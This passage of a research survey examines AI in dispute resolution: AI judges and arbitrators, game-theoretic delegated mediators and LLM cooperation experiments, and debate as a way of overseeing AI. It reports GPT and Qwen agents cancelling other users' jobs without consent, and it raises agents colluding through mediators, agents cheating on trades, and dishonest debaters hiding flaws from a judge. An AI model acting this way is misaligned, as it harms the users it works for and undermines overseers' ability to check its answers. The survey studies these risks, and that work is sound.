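Quebec, California and the EU all require human judgement, but people and models can be compared on how they decide. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared them in *Judge AI* (2025), using a case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to US federal judges, an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Spamann and Klöhn had written several versions of the case, which differed in how strongly precedent favoured upholding the conviction and in a legally irrelevant factor, how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

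The 31 judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's, while precedent had no detectable effect. Their written reasons never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, much as law students had done. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

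This is one unusual case, and only about eight judges decided each of its four versions. Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute over which state's law should govern a claim after a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same dispute did so 52% of the time. But in some versions the law was a flexible standard, so judges who departed from the expected answer were not necessarily wrong.

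Whether the models are better judges depends on how strictly a judge should follow the law. Someone planning a business or signing a contract needs to know in advance what a court will do, and a judge who follows the law makes that possible. It is also unfair for two people who did the same thing to get different results because one is more likeable, especially when the written reasons conceal it. But people who write rules can't foresee every case, and a judge who bends a rule may prevent an injustice they never intended. Much of the law is written to leave room for this. In the Quebec case, Sheehan similarly doubted that AI could take account of community values and personal circumstances in new situations.

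The experiments don't settle this, but they weaken one defence of human judges, which is that they depart from a rule out of mercy for people it treats harshly. Mercy is a good reason to depart from a rule, but a 45-point gap between two defendants whom the law treats alike looks more like favouritism.

Small consumer disputes are closer to the cases that AI might soon decide. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test of AI models on 99 complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about matters such as unauthorised withdrawals. Panels of human jurors had already decided these complaints through Kleros, an online dispute service. The researchers gave each model the case files and rules that the jurors had used.

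ChatGPT 5.5 decided for the customer in 3 of the 99 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors. The researchers also ran the cases through a newer version, Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with the older version 89% of the time. But customers lost so often that two judges deciding at random, while favouring the company as often as these two versions did, would agree 82% of the time. Ten of the 14 customers who won with the older version lost with the newer one, and one customer who had lost won.

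The change came from a stricter view of who has to prove what. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been unused since 2022, and Lemon produced nothing to show that the customer had authorised it. The older version treated this as strong evidence of fraud and found for the customer. The newer version also judged Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim.

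The newer version's reasoning is more orthodox, but the customer could not get Lemon's security records, and a strict rule about proof favours whichever side holds the records. The 99 cases have no independent answer key, so nobody can say which version was more accurate.

The researchers, who all have roles at Kleros, suggest using panels of different models to even out their leanings. This works only if the models lean in different directions. A majority vote of the three versions tested here would have given the customers between four and seven wins, fewer than Claude Opus 4.7 gave them by itself. (The ways in which AI judges can be biased, or influenced by a disputant, need separate treatment.)

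### Helping a human judge in steps

A human judge could also use AI for parts of a decision without receiving a finished draft. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for disputes over motor insurance claims and over internet addresses that resemble a company's trademark, such as ggroupon.com. A language model first sorts each case into agreed facts, points of disagreement, demands and arguments. The system then judges which side is stronger overall, recommends accepting or rejecting each demand, and labels each argument strong or weak. It must not recommend accepting two demands that contradict each other.

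In one insurance case, a truck owner took out a policy on 19 December 2002 and reported the truck stolen on 23 December. The insurer said that thieves had taken it on 18 December and that the owner had shown its inspector a different vehicle. Setting out the arguments and labelling the strength of each helps a human judge see that nearly everything depends on the date of the theft. If the system calls the insurer's argument strong, the judge can ask what evidence supports it, and can reject that label without discarding the rest. If the system drafted an award instead, the judge would have to work backwards from the conclusion to find the same weak point.

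Pawar and colleagues tested three models, without training them on past disputes, by comparing their answers with the real decisions. That comparison has two limits. First, the human decision-makers didn't all agree. In the truck case, a district commission sent the owner to the civil courts, but a state commission ordered the insurer to pay, and a national commission upheld that order. Second, the official record of a decided case is tidier than what a judge receives at the start, because someone who knows the outcome has already picked out the facts that matter.

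### Binding AI decisions in small claims

None of these systems yet offers a cheap binding decision to a buyer and seller arguing over a $100 jersey. The American Arbitration Association's $2,500 fee is 25 times the jersey's price. Much of the expense is the human arbitrator, whom the Association promises and whose role the Quebec ruling and the California statute both protect. Very small claims may go undecided unless AI decides them alone.

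Suppose a customer has a claim worth $500, a human arbitrator is right 90% of the time and charges $600, and an AI is right 85% of the time and charges $50. In this example, whoever files pays the fee and never gets it back. The table shows the customer's average gain from filing.

| Claim | Human arbitrator | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | −$150 | $375 |
| Baseless | −$550 | $25 |

A sensible customer never files with a human arbitrator, so the greater accuracy of that process doesn't help customers. Filing with the AI is worthwhile for customers with valid claims, but also for those with baseless ones, because filing costs $50 and a 15% chance of winning $500 is worth $75. Raising the fee to $80 would deter baseless claims and still leave valid ones well worth filing. A cheap arbitrator therefore has to be reasonably accurate, or its mistakes will attract people who hope to profit from them.

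Small claimants would also give up less than it may seem. Since 2025, arbitrators under the Association's ordinary consumer rules have decided disputes of $25,000 or less on documents alone unless they think a hearing is necessary, according to Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association announces new consumer and employment arbitration rules* (2025). Previously, either side could insist on a hearing. The fair comparison is therefore often between a model and a human arbitrator who read the same documents.

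Neither a human nor an AI arbitrator can tell from two contradictory screenshots whether the jersey seller rewrote the listing after the sale. The shopping site's edit history could show this, so an AI arbitrator with access to it might do better than a more experienced human without it.

The objections concern power more than accuracy. A builder and a plasterer can each decide whether to accept an AI arbitrator, but a customer who clicks "agree" on an exchange's terms has little choice. The company writes the clause and takes part in thousands of disputes, so it can test several models on old cases and name the one it prefers. The Lemon experiment shows that this choice could decide many claims. Gorer also worries that expensive cases would still go to careful human judges while everyone else's went to AI.

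A human arbitrator who misreads a refund clause gets only their own cases wrong, but a model that misreads it may do so for every customer of the company. Having one model decide all the cases also makes it easier to inspect. Before anyone relied on it, consumer groups could run it through hundreds of invented cases that differ only in who is complaining, a test no human arbitrator would sit through. If the developer then fixed a fault, the fix would apply everywhere the model is used.

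Making the decision final is the hardest part to justify. Courts decline to review an arbitrator's legal mistakes largely because the parties chose that person's judgement and agreed to accept it. That reasoning hardly fits a customer who chose neither the arbitrator nor the model. One remedy is to let the customer reject the AI's decision and ask for a human one, while the company remains bound if the customer accepts. At Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, where humans decide, a final decision already binds the firm only if the customer accepts it, and a customer who doesn't can still go to court. If customers could reject the AI's decision, the company would have less to gain from picking a model that favours it, because customers who thought they had lost unfairly would ask for the human arbitrator. The saving from using AI would depend on how many customers asked for a human decision.

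## Mediators that act for AI agents

AI systems in a dispute can use a third arrangement besides ordinary mediation and arbitration. A software agent can read another program's rule, let that program decide for it, and give up the technical means of reversing that choice. The program is then a delegated mediator, as in game theory, which acts for the agent rather than only communicating with it.

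### A swap that neither side will start

Suppose two delivery firms each use an AI agent to book time at a loading dock. Each agent holds a slot worth 1 to its own firm and 2 to the other firm. Both firms would gain from a swap, but each agent must decide whether to release its slot without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff for the agent choosing the row.

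| | Other releases | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Keep** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with releasing the slot as cooperating and keeping it as defecting. An agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two agents that care only about their own firms both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

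A mediator who only talks can't solve this. As Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, point out, messages and recommendations leave defecting the better choice for each side. But suppose a program offers to act for any agent that asks, under a published rule. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. Neither has to use it. An agent now has three options, with these payoffs:

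| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Whatever the other agent does, delegating to the mediator earns an agent more than cooperating and at least as much as defecting. If the other agent cooperates without using the mediator, the mediator acts for only one agent and defects, which earns that agent 3, the same as defecting itself. If the other agent defects, the mediator defects too, and the delegating agent gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating. If both delegate, each gets 2. An agent that defected on its own while the other delegated would get only 1, because the mediator would defect for the other agent.

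Whether agents have a good reason to delegate depends on what the mediator does when only one of them delegates. One sample mediator in Tewolde and colleagues' paper cooperates no matter how many agents delegate. Delegating to it is the same as cooperating, so an agent that defects against a delegator gets a payoff of 3, and nobody has a good reason to delegate.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the general theory in a 2009 paper. In a mediated equilibrium, everyone delegates and no agent could do better by backing out while the others stay in. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarise two of the paper's results. The agents never need to tell the mediator anything except whether they are joining. Symmetric games, where all the players are in the same position, always have a mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff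 the game allows.

Delegation resembles arbitration in that the decision binds whoever has agreed to it. But arbitration can't begin until both sides agree, whereas an agent can delegate first and alone without risking exploitation. The mediator can't make the other agent delegate too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent that is certain the other will defect gets a payoff of 1 whether it delegates or not.

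### Larger groups

With more than two agents, several may back out together. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* therefore uses a stricter standard, the strong mediated equilibrium, in which no group can make all its members better off by leaving. The dock swap meets this standard because no outcome gives both agents more than 2.

A mediator in a vote may be able to deter a single voter from refusing to delegate, but not a group. Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, imagine five voters and four options, where the option with the most votes wins. If one voter refuses to delegate, the mediator can cast the other four votes for whatever that voter likes least, which is a strong reason not to refuse. Suppose, though, that two voters want option *a*, while the other three each have a different favourite but all rank *a* last. If everyone votes honestly, *a*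 wins with two votes, and the other options get one each. But the three can refuse together and all vote for *b*, which wins by three to two because the mediator has only two votes left. Peleg and Procaccia construct other voting rules that do withstand groups that refuse together, assuming everyone's preferences are common knowledge.

Punishment can also hurt the agents that stayed loyal. In another of their examples, the mediator deters one dishonest voter by threatening to elect an option that all three voters rank last. A human mediator might well be unwilling to carry out this threat, much as Kydd doubted that a statesman who wants peace would ever let a war happen to keep a rule. A program will carry it out if it is coded to, and that certainty may deter the voter so that the punishment is never needed.

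What a mediator can achieve also depends on what it knows. Some mediators know only who has delegated to them. Others, such as a network router that handles everyone's traffic, can also see what everyone else is doing and respond to it. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, identifies a natural class of these better-informed mediators that can reach fair and efficient outcomes even when groups can defect together.

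A mediator with money can also influence agents by promising them payments. Tennenholtz gives the example of two agents choosing between a fast server and a slow one. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast server to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. Sharing a server halves its value to each. The mediator promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent now prefers the fast server whatever the second does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and the second prefers the slow one (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). They end up on different servers and the mediator pays nothing, although the agents must believe that it could have paid. Promises can secure an outcome without payment only if it was already an equilibrium. In the dock swap, the mediator would have to pay each agent at least 1 for releasing its slot, so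 delegation is cheaper.

### Training a mediator that agents want to join

A person can write the rule for the dock swap in two lines, but in a long game with many moves, nobody knows the right rule beforehand. Ivanov and colleagues therefore had the mediator learn it by reinforcement learning, alongside the agents. Each agent learned from its own rewards whether to act for itself or commit to the mediator, and the mediator learned how to act for every group of agents that might commit.

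The obvious reward for the mediator is the total payoff of the agents that have committed. This reward was enough in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents committed about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate when both had committed and to defect when only one had.

A mediator that acts only in its members' interest fails to get all three agents to join in the following game. Each agent has one unit, which it can keep or put into a common pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among the three, whether or not they contributed. If all contribute, each ends up 1 better off than if nobody had. The mediator will contribute for its members as soon as it has two, because each then gains 1/3. But the third agent then gains 4/3 without contributing, which is more than the 1 it would gain by joining, so it stays out.

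Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained the mediator under two constraints:

- An agent that joins must expect at least as much as it would get by leaving.
- An agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by joining.

In the example, the mediator can satisfy both by contributing only 75% of the time when two agents have joined. The outsider's expected gain falls from 4/3 to 1, so it no longer does better by staying out. Each member's expected gain also falls, from 1/3 to 1/4, while the third agent stays out.

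To enforce the constraints, a neural network predicts each agent's future reward both inside and outside the group. When the mediator acts for agent i, training then maximises

R = (sum of all members' rewards) + λᵢ × (agent i's reward) − (sum over outsiders of μⱼ × agent j's reward)

The weight λᵢ grows whenever agent i would do better by leaving, which makes the mediator give more weight to that agent's payoff. The weight μⱼ grows whenever outsider j does better than it would by joining, which makes the mediator give less weight to that outsider's payoff. Both weights shrink once the constraints hold with room to spare. The table gives the average payoff in the one-round game, scaled so that 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody does.

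| Agents | No mediator | Rewarded for total payoff only | With both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

With three agents, the constrained mediator contributed 77% of the time for a group of two, close to the theoretical 75%.

The constraints make joining worthwhile but don't guarantee a fair split. Ivanov and colleagues also tested a prisoner's dilemma in which the second agent can sacrifice itself, giving the first agent 5 and itself nothing. The unconstrained mediator ordered the sacrifice because it yields a total of 5, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation, and the second agent refused to join. The constrained mediator chose cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. On average, the first agent gets about 3.2 and the second about 1.2, whereas each would have had 1 without a mediator.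 The first agent therefore takes nearly all of the benefit, leaving the second just enough to keep it from leaving.

Longer commitments make the mediator more powerful. In a two-round game, one agent loses 1 by cooperating in the first round and gains 2 by cooperating in the second. When that agent could decide afresh each round, it committed to the mediator in the first round about 1% of the time. When one decision covered both rounds, it committed 99% of the time. A longer commitment lets an agent accept a loss now for a gain later, much as disputants trade one issue for another. It also exposes the agent to the mediator's mistakes for longer.

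All these games are small, and Ivanov and colleagues chose them because the best policy was already known. The results don't show that the method would find a good rule in a game where nobody knows one.

### Language models that choose their own mediator

Tewolde and colleagues brought mediators to language models, and compared them with other ways of getting selfish players to cooperate. Six models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their instructions were to maximise their own points. They played four games in every possible combination, three times each, with neutral labels in place of "cooperate" and "defect":

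- the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the dock swap
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5 and the lower number wins a bonus at the other's expense
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with a partner who may keep the returns
- a three-player public goods game like the one with the common pot

Without help, all the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it rarely cooperated in the public goods game.

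The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism. With repetition, the same players met again and remembered each other's last three moves. With reputation, players changed partners but could see each partner's past moves. With mediation, each model first proposed a mediator by stating what the mediator would do if one player delegated to it, if two did, and so on. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and each could delegate to the winning mediator or act alone. The models proposed and voted on contracts in the same way, but a contract attached payments to each action and took effect only if everyone signed. In the dock swap, for example, a contract might say that whoever keeps its slot pays the other agent 2. Keeping the slot is then worth 1 and releasing it is worth 2, whatever the other agent does.

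The next table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 83% | 84% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 81% | 78% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 47% | 88% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 70% | 80% |

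Reputation did worse, averaging 32%, or 23% when players could also see the histories of their partners' earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can in principle sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, though the simpler form of reputation does so in a weaker kind of equilibrium than the others. The differences in results therefore come largely from how the models used the mechanisms.

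Almost all of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game, the only one with three players. The rules of that game suggest that mediation did worse there because it needed all three players to delegate. If a mediator contributes for two players, the third gets 2 points by staying out and 1.5 by joining. Proposals had to name one fixed action for each number of delegators, so a 75% solution like the one above wasn't available. A sound mediator therefore had to contribute only when all three delegated, and one erratic player could make everyone defect again. A well-designed contract makes contributing the best choice for each player separately, so once everyone has signed, one player's mistake doesn't remove the others' reasons to contribute.

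Some players were erratic. Under mediation, GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain, while Claude and the two Gemini versions reached 85–87%. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". The models also proposed some weak mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed mediators, but the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. The vote helped because the group needed only one good proposal.

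Contracts had a failure of their own. They move points between players, so a generous player can end up paying for the others. In the public goods game Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point that everyone gets when all defect, while Qwen averaged 1.78. (Claude's average varied a great deal between runs.)

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population whose users gradually switch to whichever model earns the most. Without a mechanism, the little cooperation there was almost disappeared. With mediation or contracts, cooperation rose to almost 100%, because models that delegated sensibly replaced those that didn't. This is encouraging, since agents that defect in the plain game will presumably become more common as developers optimise them to win.

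Cooperation between the players may be bad for everyone else. In the story behind the traveller's dilemma, two sellers set prices, so a mediator that helps them cooperate helps them keep prices high. Tewolde and colleagues mention collusion as a risk, and a delegated mediator would be a very effective way to collude.

### Negotiation, mediation or a formula

Most disputes between agents involve more than two options. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) had two agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 argue over a simulated power grid. One agent's goal was to keep costs down, which for the evening hour in dispute meant running two diesel generators at full power and draining the batteries. The other's goal was to keep reserves for an emergency, which meant having the generators off and the batteries charging.

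The agents settled the matter in three ways, with 20 trials of each. They negotiated directly, worked through an AI mediator that proposed compromises, or sent their demands to a fixed procedure. The procedure takes a weighted average of the two demands and asks each agent to respond, for up to ten rounds. After the first round, an agent's weight is

w = (distance of its first demand from the latest compromise) ÷ (distance of its current demand from that compromise)

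An agent that has halved its distance gets a weight of 2, so the next compromise moves towards it. This rewards flexibility, but it would also reward exaggeration, because an agent that opens with twice what it wants and then retreats to its true position can double its weight without giving up anything. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because each agent was instructed to open with its real optimum.

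The scores below run from 0, the worst outcome for that agent, to 1, the best.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserves agent |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the opening demands evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| AI mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Direct negotiation gave the best average for the cost agent and the highest total. Its outcomes were efficient, in that neither agent could have gained without a loss to the other. They also varied a lot from one trial to the next, and Poudel and colleagues found that more structure made them more consistent and more even, but somewhat less efficient. The gain in evenness doesn't appear in the averages, where the gap between the agents is widest with the mediator. However, if direct negotiation favours one agent in one trial and the other in the next, those differences can cancel out in the averages.

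In the trial described in detail, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The fixed procedure ran out of rounds because the reserves agent refused to let the batteries discharge, and the procedure then imposed its last compromise. A grid needs a decision every hour, so some such default is unavoidable, but it also means that a side still holding out has an outcome imposed on it, as in arbitration.

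The study used two copies of one model in one dispute, and the mediator had no confidential information to protect or pass between them. It gives reason not to assume that two capable agents need a mediator, but it provides little evidence about agents from different developers that have reasons to deceive each other.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Instead of sending separate agents to a mediator, people could all give their requests to one agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios with up to five recent models. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI use that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their fixes merged before a software release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, where booking one meant moving somebody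 else. The table compares a team of agents, one per user, that can message each other with a single shared agent. Figures for the first two settings are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they had displaced.

| Setting | Opus 5, one each | Opus 5, shared | Sonnet 5, one each | Sonnet 5, shared |
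|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person had a special request. The shared agent honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

Surprisingly little of this was hard bargaining. In the research budget, most agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't received it by the time it paid. There was real conflict too. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did.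 Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so it is risky to judge by the group's total alone.

The best remedy depended on the setting. In the research budget, adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank everyone's jobs by value enabled teams of four and eight to outperform the shared agent. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's teams to 95%. For the group orders, letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference. Having the platform block payment until the paying agent had read its messages helped much more. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with this block, Opus 5's teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without it.

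None of this shows that each user would choose the shared agent, because the users could not leave and the main scores measured what the group achieved. A researcher whose jobs rank last may get nothing from an agent that ranks them correctly, and might do better with a pushy agent of their own. Ivanov and colleagues' first constraint addresses this problem. A shared agent that people could leave would have to give the lowest-ranked user some reason to stay, even if that lowered the group's total.

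### Where the assumptions fail

Delegated mediators work on paper because the theory assumes that everyone knows the payoffs, trusts the mediator and can't go back on a delegation.

How much the mediator has to know depends on the game. It needs only the order of the payoffs for the dock swap, but errors in the exact numbers can matter for the common pot. If contributions grow by a factor of 1.8 but the mediator believes that they double, it contributes 75% of the time for a group of two. The outsider then expects to gain 0.9 by staying out and 0.8 by joining, so it stays out. The mediator could ask the agents for the true figures, but they may have reasons to misstate them, and a delegated mediator is no better than any other at solving that problem.

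In the experiments, the mediator was the researchers' own software, so trust was not an issue. Elsewhere, a mediator might not follow its published rule. If the dock mediator secretly favoured one firm, it could cooperate on behalf of the other firm's agent when only that agent delegated. That agent would then get 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting.

A delegation that an agent can take back is worse than none. Suppose one agent delegates but keeps its password to the booking system. Since both agents have delegated, the mediator releases both slots, and the agent with the password quickly rebooks its own. It gets 3 and the honest agent gets 0. Ivanov and colleagues avoid this by routing every committed agent's moves through the mediator, and mention that cryptography could be an alternative. The simplest solution is for the mediator to control the last step, as the dock's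 own booking system does, and as the platform did when it blocked payment in the group orders. Even then, the agent needs its owner's authority to make the swap.

### When agents trade and something goes wrong

A mediator that controls the last step can guarantee that two slots change hands, but not that the slots are any good. Suppose one agent keeps a good slot and hands over one at a dock it knows will be closed. It gets 3 and the other agent gets 0, as if it had defected, but the mediator has recorded a successful swap. The agents now have an ordinary dispute about a fact. Leaving the dispute to reputation extends the problem to all the other players, who, as Tewolde and colleagues note, then have to judge correctly who was at fault.

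One procedure that would suit trade between agents is a deposit. Each agent pays D before the swap, and a checking program decides afterwards whether either of them cheated. A cheat loses its deposit with probability q, and an honest agent loses its deposit by mistake with probability e. The mediator keeps forfeited deposits, so nobody profits from a false complaint. Against an honest partner, cheating is worth 3 − qD and honesty 2 − eD. Honesty pays better if

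(q − e) × D > 1

If the checker catches half of all cheats and wrongly condemns one honest agent in ten, a deposit of 3 is enough to deter cheating. Honest agents expect a payoff of 1.7, cheats expect 1.5, and agents that stay out of the market get 1. If the checker wrongly condemns three honest agents in ten, the deposit has to exceed 5 to deter cheating. With a deposit of 6, honest agents expect only 0.2, so they stop trading. In general, a deposit can both deter cheats and keep honest agents in the market only if the checker is more than twice as likely to condemn a cheat as an honest agent.

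A program that can read the dock's calendar should easily pass that test for a closed dock. The test is much harder to pass if the agents are trading a market forecast or software, because a fault may be hard to find and the agent that made the product knows far more about it than whoever judges it.

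## How debate between AI systems works

Debate helps a poorly informed judge by having a well-informed opponent attack each argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a way of training AI. They wanted to reward models for good answers to questions that are too hard for the people giving the rewards. The procedure is a game:

1. Two debaters, usually copies of one model, receive a question.
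2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, with an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner earns a reward and the loser earns nothing.

One AI system wins the debate only if the other loses, so neither gains by covering up the other's mistakes. A reward model can learn to predict people's verdicts, so people don't have to judge every debate. After training, a debating system can answer questions without a debate.

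Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. If Alice now switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bob has already shown that Alaska wasn't the best answer. The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out other points, such as the beaches or the weather. A complete case would be a huge tree of points and replies, but one path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole. Similarly, an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

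Debate relies on the assumption that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the assumption as something to test, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

Unlike in a trial, neither side in a debate has to defend a bad case, because both debaters may give the same answer. A debater also loses if its opponent refutes any one of its points, whereas a lawyer with four good points and a bad one may still win. But debate can't replace missing evidence. If nobody had kept the jersey listing's edit history, two debaters could argue about the listing without settling the dispute.

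### One wrong invoice in 1,024

Suppose a firm has 1,024 invoices that add up to $51,200. Alice says the total is $51,300 and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to look at one invoice.

Alice has to divide her total between the first 512 invoices and the rest, and she says $25,700 and $25,600. The judge checks only that these add up to $51,300. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Bob knows that the first 512 invoices come to $25,600, so he picks that half, and Alice has to divide it again. The disputed part shrinks to 256 invoices, then 128, and after ten rounds to a single invoice, which Alice is by then committed to saying is for $148. The judge looks at the invoice, sees that it is for $48, and declares Bob the winner.

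Alice could spread the extra $100 over many invoices, but that would only give Bob more errors to choose from. If her total had been right, she could have given correct figures every time, and Bob would have ended up at an invoice that matched. The judge does ten additions and reads one invoice, and a list twice as long would need only one more round. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in an enormous range, and the judge's last step is to check whether one number is prime.

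The judge's work is light because Bob knows the true sum of every part. Much of what follows concerns what happens when he doesn't.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Complexity theory classifies questions by the resources needed to answer them. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. Irving and colleagues let the judge be any polynomial-time program and put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

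A judge of this kind can alone answer the questions in the class P. If one advocate supplies a proof, the judge can also confirm a "yes" to any question in NP, the class where every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time program can check. For example, it may be hard to find out whether a van can make forty deliveries within 100 kilometres, but it is easy to check a route that does it.

A proof of this kind is no help with a question like "Can White force a win from here?" A game that White won doesn't settle it, because Black may have played badly. White needs a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on. In symbols,

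∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

where q is the question, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is the judge's check at the end. A debate has the same form. Alice chooses x₀ and x₂ to make H come out as 1, and Bob chooses x₁ and x₃ to stop her. If the statement is true, Alice has a winning response to anything Bob says, and if it is false, Bob has one to anything Alice says.

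With a polynomial number of turns, statements of this form cover exactly the class PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any PSPACE question, including the prime count and who wins a board game with a limited number of moves.

Optimal play requires both debaters to always find the best move, which in these examples can take more computation than any machine could do. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hope that debaters who play nearly perfectly will also be nearly honest, but the theorem doesn't show this. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying, because two honest debaters may forget how to expose lies they no longer encounter, and whichever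 one starts lying again would then win. A human judge, unlike the one in the theorem, may also be prejudiced and reject a true premise that both debaters accept.

### Errors that neither side can find

In the invoice example, Bob might have seen a bank statement that proves the total is $51,200 but not know the sum of any part. When Alice divides her figure, he knows that at least one half is wrong, but he can only guess which. If the whole error is in one invoice, he has an even chance of guessing right in each round, and one chance in 1,024 of guessing right in all ten. If he guesses wrong in any round, the judge sees a correct invoice and Alice wins.

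In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that people could produce this situation on purpose. They had human debaters argue about physics problems in front of human judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of their words. It lets Bob question a copy of Alice that doesn't know which part of her argument he went on to attack. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong, with a few errors that neither can locate.

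Alice can build such an argument without knowing which of its claims are false. She starts with the answer she has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that this claim supports her answer, then repeats the process for the new claim, and so on. In the end she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

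A mathematical example shows why Bob can't find the flaw in Alice's argument. There is a fast test for whether a number is prime, but no known fast way to find the factors of a number that isn't. Suppose the test shows that a 600-digit number is not prime, but Alice insists that it is. She argues that it has no factors below a certain point and none above it. If Bob could always tell which half of such an argument was false, he could quickly find a factor by repeatedly halving the range. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because factoring is known to be hard. In the physics debates, they saw no way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones.

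Telling the judge to side with the doubter doesn't work either, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long, correct argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless they contain many flaws. Much expert knowledge can't be put into either kind of argument. For example, an engineer may have good reason to be 90% sure that a bridge is safe without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

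### Writing out every step

If Alice had been required to write down a running total after each invoice, Bob could have found the first line where the total rose by the wrong amount and pointed to it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds a protocol on this idea. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

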